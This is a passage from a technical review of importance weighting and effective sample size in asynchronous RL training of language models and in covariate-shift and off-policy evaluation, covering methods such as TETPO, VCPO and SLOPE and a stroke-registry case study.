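For each prompt's group of eight responses, TETPO uses the bisection search to find the largest exponent, up to 1, that keeps the group's ESS fraction at or above 85%. It then normalises the weights within the group. Normalising across the whole batch would change how much each prompt counts. In the running example, the exponent is 0.40, which reduces the heavy example's weight from 11 to 2.6 and its share to 23%.

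Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested the method with each response's staleness drawn at random between 1 and 32. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three seeds.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GSPO | 39.0% | 16.1% |
| GEPO | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| TETPO | 44.4% | 18.5% |

TETPO led by 2.1 and 2.3 points, and the standard deviation across seeds was below one point for every method. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe GEPO's denominator as an average of the current model's probabilities, but the code of Zhang and colleagues uses the behaviour policy's probabilities, so the reported GEPO result may be for a different method.

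TETPO was not compared with VCPO, P3O or a version of itself with an exponent of zero, which gives every response in a group the same weight. The last comparison would be particularly informative because strong tempering leaves the weights almost equal. If the log weights are normally distributed with standard deviation s, an ESS fraction of 85% requires an exponent of about 0.4/s. At s = 4 the exponent is 0.1, which reduces a thousandfold difference between two responses' weights to about twofold. TETPO may therefore have performed better partly because its weights barely depended on the ratios.

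The method guarantees two bounds for any batch, however far the policies have drifted. The average squared distance of the normalised weights from 1 is at most 1/0.85 − 1, or about 0.18. The squared length of a group's weighted gradient is at most 1/0.85 times the average squared length of its responses' gradients. These bounds limit how large an update can be, but not how much it would vary if the model generated new responses. They also do not cover the bias from normalising within small groups or from using the same responses to choose the exponent.

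Another theorem bounds the difference in average reward between the tempered target and the current model, but only for a fixed exponent and exact ratios. The ratios in the experiments were approximate because the generating software sampled only from the most probable tokens at each position, and the recorded probabilities did not reflect that restriction.

TETPO also applies PPO clipping after tempering, with a range of 0.8 to 1.2, and its ESS guarantee applies only before clipping. In any group that needs tempering, the normalised weights have a standard deviation of 0.42, so some must lie outside this range. The heavy example's normalised weight is 2.3, and if its advantage is positive, clipping removes its gradient. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues present the absence of zero weights as an advantage over M2PO, but they acknowledge that clipping can still remove a response's gradient.

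### Replaying old responses less often

A training program can also reduce concentration by using less old data. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, store past attempts at a task and reuse them for extra updates. Prioritised replay, an established technique, draws attempts with large rewards or penalties more often. Ma and colleagues found that old attempts with high priority then kept returning long after they had stopped being useful, so they multiply each priority by

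exp(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the attempt's age in updates. With their default of τ = 500, the priority halves about every 350 updates.

They derive this form from the upper bound exp(−KL) on the ESS fraction by assuming that the KL divergence grows in proportion to age. That is reasonable if successive updates point in unrelated directions, but if the model keeps moving in one direction, the KL divergence initially grows as the square of age. The method never measures the ESS, so it cannot respond when the model changes faster than expected.

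On a task that required searching for answers, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a peak success rate of 74% with replay and the age factor, compared with 51% without replay and 34% with replay but no age factor. The two replay runs make the fairer comparison, because replay adds extra updates. The best τ depended on the task. On a box-pushing puzzle, τ = 500 worked best and τ = 1,500 failed completely, while on a navigation task τ = 1,000 worked best and τ = 1,500 was nearly as good. Ma and colleagues suggest setting τ from the measured divergence in future work.

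### The same batch under each method

The table applies each method to ten tokens or responses weighted as in the running example, where the heaviest one starts with 55% of the total weight.

| Method | What it measures | What it changes | Heavy example's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCPO | ESS over responses | Step size and baseline | 47%, from its cap of 8 |
| P3O | ESS over tokens | Cap and KL penalty | 10% |
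| M2PO | Average squared log ratio | Which tokens count | 0% |
| GEPO | Behaviour policy's probabilities in a group | Denominator of the weight | Depends on the probabilities |
| TETPO | ESS in each group | Exponent of the weights | 23%, before clipping |
| Freshness-aware replay | Age | Which old data return | Not applicable |

VCPO's step-size rule shortens a concentrated update without changing its direction. P3O, M2PO and TETPO change the direction and introduce more bias. P3O also makes the weights smaller overall, but Adam largely cancels a lasting change in gradient scale, so the main effect is to strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward. Replaying fresher data reduces the mismatch itself, as does copying the current model to the generating software.

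### Does low ESS cause collapse?

Huang and colleagues believe that concentrated weights destabilise training. In their account, a few responses dominate an update, the noisy update moves the model a long way, and the next set of weights is even more concentrated. The order of events in their failed runs fits this account.

However, steady drift would also make the ESS collapse before the KL divergence rises sharply, even without noise. If log ratios are normally distributed with variance v, the KL divergence is v/2 and the ESS fraction is exp(−v). At v = 1, the ESS fraction has already fallen to 37%, while the KL divergence is only 0.5. At v = 10, the ESS fraction is practically zero and the KL divergence is 5.

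The correlations that Zhang and colleagues report have a similar weakness. They range from 0.76 to 0.96 among measures that include the KL divergence, the variance of the weights and the error in the estimated advantage. These all depend on the gap between the same two policies, so they would rise together whatever caused the collapse. Zhang and colleagues caution that correlation does not imply causation, and note that some runs collapsed while others with the same delay did not.

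The ablation of VCPO's baseline is better evidence that noise matters. The new baseline reduces gradient variance without changing the weights, the staleness or the learning rate, and using it alone made training more stable. The test is imperfect because, with capped weights, the baseline also shifts the average gradient.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that noise from concentrated weights does not easily explain. The study trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models with ordinary GRPO, varying the learning rate and the number of updates made before the model was copied again to the generating software. The product of the two determined whether a run collapsed. All runs with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less remained stable, and all those at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed.

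Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, collapse came after 32 updates whether the program copied the model every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Halving the rate doubled the time to collapse. If concentrated weights determined the timing, the staler data from less frequent copying should have led to earlier collapse. The measurement was coarse, though, because Song and colleagues dated each collapse by the first copied model whose responses scored badly. With copies every 32 updates, the earliest collapse they could record was at update 32.

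They attribute the pattern to persistent drift. Stale data bias each update towards the direction the model has recently moved, so the model keeps going that way. Adam makes the steps roughly equal in length, so the distance travelled depends on the sum of the learning rates, and training fails once the model has moved too far. The feedback loop that Li, Zhou and Lan describe also starts with bias rather than noise.

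Song and colleagues found that successive gradients became more closely aligned near collapse, which supports this explanation. If a different handful of responses dominated each batch at random, those gradients would point in largely unrelated directions. But the researchers tracked rewards and gradient alignment, not the ESS, and GRPO does not multiply ratios along a response as VCPO does. Drift could explain the failures they observed, while noise contributed to those that Huang and colleagues observed.

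Staleness has other effects that could be responsible. *BAPO* (2025) reports that under GRPO, staler data made the model's token choices lose variety faster and made PPO clipping remove more tokens. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages. Its remedy filters updates without using a batch-level measure of the weights' second moment.

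Song and colleagues' results suggest another reason why VCPO might work. VCPO lowers the learning rate when the ESS falls, which could bring the product of learning rate and staleness back into the stable range. The benefit would then come from smaller updates, and the ESS would only indicate when to make them. When Huang and colleagues tested a constant low learning rate, the ESS was similar to VCPO's but accuracy was lower, so a healthy ESS did not by itself ensure good learning.

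These results make low ESS a credible warning sign of instability, and probably one source of it when training assigns a weight to each whole response. They do not establish that low ESS is the general cause of collapse. A decisive experiment would have to change how concentrated the weights are without changing the average update.

One way to test whether low ESS itself causes collapse is to add artificial weights to on-policy training. A random tenth of the responses get a weight of 5.5 and the rest get 0.5, regardless of their content. The weights average 1, so the expected gradient does not change, but the ESS fraction falls to 31%. More extreme weights would lower it further. If low ESS causes collapse, the run should fail even though all its responses come from the current policy. If it only learns more slowly, noise alone is not enough to cause collapse.

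The opposite test would keep stale responses and their capped ratios but use many more responses per update, which reduces the noise and leaves the bias in place. Adam would move the model faster when the gradients are less noisy, so the researchers would also have to match the distance the model moves. The larger batches should prevent the collapse if noise is the cause, but if bias is the cause, the model should fail after about as many updates as before.

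To test VCPO's step-size rule, researchers could record the learning rates from one run and apply them in shuffled order to another run with a different seed. Both runs would have the same average learning rate, but only the first would lower its learning rate in response to a fall in its own ESS. If VCPO works by damping unreliable updates, the first run should be more stable. Each of these tests would need several seeds, since some runs can collapse while others with identical settings don't.

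## How tight should the limit be?

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the source distribution and 50% of the target. Each of its members has an importance weight of 50, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.5. The ESS fraction in a large sample is 4%. Capping the weights at 10 raises it to 29%, but the group's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 17%. The ESS doesn't measure this shift, which leaves the model training for a population in which the group has a third of its target share.

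Whether the cap helps depends on how much the group's average loss differs from everyone else's. Let d be that difference, and σ the standard deviation of the losses within the group and within the rest. The cap moves a third of the target away from the group, so it shifts the estimated loss by d/3 at any sample size. It also reduces the variance due to σ from about 25σ²/n to 3.5σ²/n. With a thousand examples, the cap lowers the mean squared error if d is below about 0.45σ. With ten thousand, d must be below 0.14σ. If the group's losses are like everyone else's, the cap adds no bias and the higher ESS reduces the error.

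The right limit therefore depends on n and d, and the ESS fraction reflects neither.

### Fixed thresholds

Many people choose an ESS fraction in advance. Finke and Thiéry used 80%, TETPO uses 85%, and Li, Zhou and Lan copied the model whenever the fraction fell below one half. Coleman and colleagues explicitly present a preset ESS as a heuristic. In medical statistics, a common minimum is 10%. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) credits this figure to a 2007 article by Kang and Schafer. None of these numbers follows from a calculation of the bias.

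A fixed fraction also does not relax as the data grow, unlike the √n cap and the threshold for the Pareto tail shape. In the example above, the ESS is 4% of the dataset, so a 10% minimum rejects the weights both for a thousand examples (an ESS of 40) and for a million (an ESS of 40,000), although the larger dataset hardly needs a limit.

*Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) advises against using the ESS as a pass/fail threshold in studies of treatment effects. The thesis simulated treated and untreated people whose characteristics drifted apart, and computed an ESS relative to a randomised experiment. The ESS fraction at first fell as the overlap shrank, as it should. But once the two groups separated completely, one version of the measure returned to 100%. Everyone's estimated chance of the treatment they received was then 1, so every weight was 1, and the weights gave no sign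 that the groups could no longer be compared.

Weights can also be badly estimated even when the ESS is reasonably high. In *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026) estimated the mean of a normal target distribution from 200 source examples, using 50 target examples to estimate the density ratio. They repeated this 100 times.

| Method | Average ESS | Typical error in the mean |
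|---|---|---|
| 50 target examples alone | 50 | 0.13 |
| 200 source examples, exact weights | 115 | 0.07 |
| 200 source examples, estimated weights | 103 | 1.11 |
| The same, tempered with exponent 0.75 | 116 | 0.95 |

The estimated weights had nearly the same average ESS as the exact ones, but about fifteen times the error. They also did far worse than the 50 target examples alone. The average ESS may hide a few runs in which one example in the tail received most of the weight. Tempering raised the ESS above that of the exact weights and reduced the error slightly, but the bias grew from −0.10 to −0.16.

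Thomas and colleagues say the best exponent and cap may vary from problem to problem. In a test on a Norwegian prostate cancer registry, tempering helped with small samples but not with large ones, as the calculation with d and σ would predict.

### Held-out target data

The most direct way to choose a limit is to train a model with each of several candidate limits and compare the models on labelled examples from the target distribution. This measures the combined effect of bias and variance, and it works for caps, exponents and penalties.

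The comparison needs enough target examples to separate the candidates. If two models have similar accuracy, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of cases, the standard error of the difference in their measured accuracy is about 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 1 point with 1,000. A few widely spaced limits are therefore more useful than a fine grid, where chance would largely determine the winner.

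Labelled target data can also be used for training. In the rare-group example, 200 target examples contain about 100 members of the group, as many as 10,000 source examples.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

In 2007, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed importance-weighted cross-validation for the common case where only the source examples have labels. The analyst divides the source data into parts, trains on all but one of them with a candidate exponent, and measures the loss on the remaining part using the full importance weights. The analyst repeats this with each part held out in turn, then chooses the exponent with the lowest average loss. This average is an almost unbiased estimate of the loss on the target.

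Coleman and colleagues preferred a preset ESS because the score must use the untempered weights. With a thousand examples from the rare-group population, about ten members of the group determine half of the score. If the analyst divides the data at random into five parts, each part has an 11% chance of containing none of them. Comparisons between candidates are somewhat steadier than the scores, since every candidate is scored on the same examples.

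Scoring with capped weights would reduce the noise, but it would measure performance on the capped target, where the group counts for only 17%, and so bias the results towards the limit being tested.

Coleman and colleagues object to weighted validation only for choosing the exponent, a choice that matters most when the weights are concentrated and the score is least reliable. They prove that a similar weighted error converges to the target error as the sample grows, and recommend it for tuning the other settings of their random forest.

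### Comparing estimates across several limits

Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid estimating the bias at all. Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a new decision rule would do. Measuring the bias of such an estimate requires the new rule's true performance, so it is as hard as the original problem, as *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) also notes. The variance is much easier to estimate. Their method, SLOPE, works as follows:

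1. Order the candidate settings from the least biased to the most biased, for example from no cap to the tightest cap.
2. For each setting i, compute the estimate and a margin c_i that its random error is very unlikely to exceed.
3. Form the interval from the estimate minus 2c_i to the estimate plus 2c_i.
4. Go down the list for as long as all the intervals so far have at least one point in common, and use the last setting for which they do.

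While the intervals share a point, noise alone could explain why the estimates differ. An interval that misses the others reveals bias. Suppose that the bias never falls along the list, and that each margin is no larger than the one before it and at least κ times as large. With high probability,

error ≤ 6 (1 + 1/κ) · min over i of ( b_i + c_i )

where b_i is an upper bound on the bias of setting i, which the analyst doesn't need to know. SLOPE thus comes within a constant factor of the best available compromise, although the factor is 18 when κ is one half.

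The rare-group example shows how this works for caps. Suppose a model is wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else, so its true error rate on the target is 50%. The table shows the intervals for a typical sample, using normalised weights and margins of two standard deviations, as Su and colleagues did in their experiments.

| Cap | Estimated error rate | Interval with 1,000 examples | Interval with 10,000 examples |
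|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18% to 82% | 40% to 60% |
| 25 | 33% | 5% to 62% | 24% to 42% |
| 10 | 17% | 0% to 34% | 11% to 22% |
| 5 | 9% | 0% to 20% | 6% to 12% |

With 10,000 examples, SLOPE selects the cap of 25, because the interval for a cap of 10 no longer overlaps the first one. With 100,000 it would use no cap. But with 1,000 examples, the uncapped estimate is noisy enough that all four intervals contain the values between 18% and 20%, so SLOPE selects the cap of 5 and reports an error rate of 9%.

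Su and colleagues also tested SLOPE on choosing two other settings. The first was how much to smooth between similar actions, where SLOPE did better overall than any fixed choice. The second was how many decisions in a sequence to correct with weights before relying on a model's predictions for the rest. For this second problem, they compared SLOPE with MAGIC, the only earlier selection method they knew of, under 106 test conditions. SLOPE was significantly better in 25% of them and significantly worse in 16%.

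Because SLOPE needs ordered candidates, it suits a list of caps or exponents, but *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) calls it impractical for choosing between different types of estimator, whose biases have no obvious order. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) notes that a looser guarantee still holds when the order is wrong. SLOPE also selects an estimate of a single number, whereas training with each limit produces a different model, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to choosing a training limit.

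### A stroke registry

Rhee used reinforcement learning to derive a treatment policy from the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The policy chose among six drug strategies for preventing blood clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. One can estimate how patients would have fared under the policy by weighting each patient by the probability of their treatments under the policy, divided by the probability of those treatments under the doctors' actual practice.

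These weights had an ESS of 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee attributes the low ESS mainly to anticoagulants given without a statin. Doctors prescribed this combination to 2.5% of patients, but the policy recommended it much more often for people with an irregular heartbeat.

A real difference in prescribing cannot explain a weight that large. Each weight is a product of two ratios, so at least one ratio exceeded 30 million, which implies that the doctors' estimated probability was below one in 30 million. A dataset of 45,000 patients cannot establish a probability that small. If the ESS and the maximum describe the same set of weights, the average weight also points to an error. With an ESS of 93.6, no patient can hold more than about 10% of the total weight, so the average must have been above 200 billion, whereas correct weights average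 1.

Rhee then capped the weights at 10 and combined them with a model of patients' outcomes. The cap reduced the variance, but the result differed by 0.055 from that of fitted Q-evaluation, a method that predicts outcomes without importance weights. This difference exceeded the tolerance of 0.02 that Rhee had set, and it was eight times the benefit estimated with fitted Q-evaluation. That benefit was only 0.0069, on a scale where one level of a seven-level disability score is worth 0.167.

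The two methods came within 0.007 of each other when Rhee changed the outcome measure to each patient's disability score minus the score predicted from their condition at admission. This cannot be attributed to the cap alone, because a policy trained on the new measure also had a higher ESS, 2.5%. The remaining difference was twice the new estimate of the benefit, which was 0.0033 and not statistically significant. Much of the original benefit had apparently come from how ill patients were on arrival, and no limit on the weights would have corrected that.

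### Collecting data where the weights are largest

Collecting more examples of the kind that get large weights, like using a defensive mixture, reduces the concentration without adding bias, if the analyst recomputes the weights for the combined dataset.

In the rare-group example, a thousand source examples include about ten members of the group and have an ESS of 40. Adding 90 randomly chosen members of the group raises the ESS to 363, and the group keeps its 50% share. Getting 90 more members by ordinary sampling would take about 9,000 new source examples and raise the ESS to only 396. The cap of 10 produced an ESS of 287 but cut the group's share by two thirds.

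Collecting new examples in these regions also tests the weights. If the density ratio is wrong there, examples that are supposed to be common in the target distribution will be hard to find.

### Using fewer features

Dropping features can make the weights more even. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that adding features never raises the population ESS. To see why, divide the features into those to keep, x₁, and those to drop, x₂. The correct weight for x₁ alone is

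w₁(x₁) = E_q[ w(x₁, x₂) | x₁ ]

which is the average of the full weights over the dropped features. Averaging cannot increase the mean square, so the variance of the weights cannot rise.

Their simulation used normal distributions whose means differed by the same amount in every feature, but the output depended only on the first feature. Decision trees trained with the exact weights became less accurate as the number of features grew.

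They also ran tests on ten real datasets. They added random noise features to most of them to reach 32 features in total, and split each dataset so that the training data had an ESS fraction below 1%. For a regression and a classification task on each dataset, they measured the error of decision trees relative to unweighted training.

| Training method | Regression: datasets better than unweighted | Classification: datasets better than unweighted |
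|---|---|---|
| True weights, all features | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Estimated weights, all features | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Estimated weights, selected features | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The true weights did worse than the estimated ones in 19 of the 20 comparisons, so errors in the weights cannot be the main reason that weighting failed. Concentration is the more likely cause. The gain from selecting features is harder to interpret because Maia Polo and Vicente did not train an unweighted tree on the selected features. Some of the gain may come from having fewer features rather than better weights, though they chose decision trees partly because irrelevant features do little harm to them. They also kept only the data splits in which the shift hurt performance most, and did not compare feature selection with capping or tempering the weights.

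Dropping the wrong feature removes the correction altogether. Without the feature that identifies the rare group, every weight in the example is 1 and the ESS fraction is 100%, but the model trains for the source distribution. Maia Polo and Vicente warn that after a feature is dropped, the relation between inputs and outputs may differ between the source and the target. They prefer selection methods that keep the features most informative about the output.

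### Adding an outcome model

Doubly robust estimation uses a model's predictions for most of the answer and importance weights only to correct them. Let m(x) be the predicted value of f for an example with features x. The estimate is

average of m(x) over target inputs + (1/n) Σ w_i (f_i − m(x_i))

If the weights are correct, the second term removes any error in m on average. Wrong weights add no bias if m is correct, because the prediction errors f_i − m(x_i) then average zero for every x.

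The variance of the second term depends on the prediction errors instead of on f itself. If the mean squared error of m is a tenth of the mean square of f, both in the rare group and elsewhere, that term's mean square falls tenfold. But a thousand source examples contain only about ten members of the rare group from which to learn m. If m predicts well for everyone else but badly for that group, the large errors occur where the weights are 50.

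The method does not solve the problem of severe concentration. In the sequential decision problems of Su and colleagues, a doubly robust estimator that weighted whole sequences performed worst overall of the four methods, largely because of its high variance. A cap can reduce that variance, and it does less harm here than to a purely weighted estimate, because the bias depends on how wrong m is about the group, not on how much the group differs from everyone else. Even with a cap, a doubly robust estimate can be far from another method's result, as Rhee's was under the standard outcome measure.

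Doubly robust estimation is most useful for estimating a single quantity, such as the target loss of a finished model or the value of a decision rule. It is less useful for training a predictor for the target, because an accurate outcome model is what the training is meant to produce.
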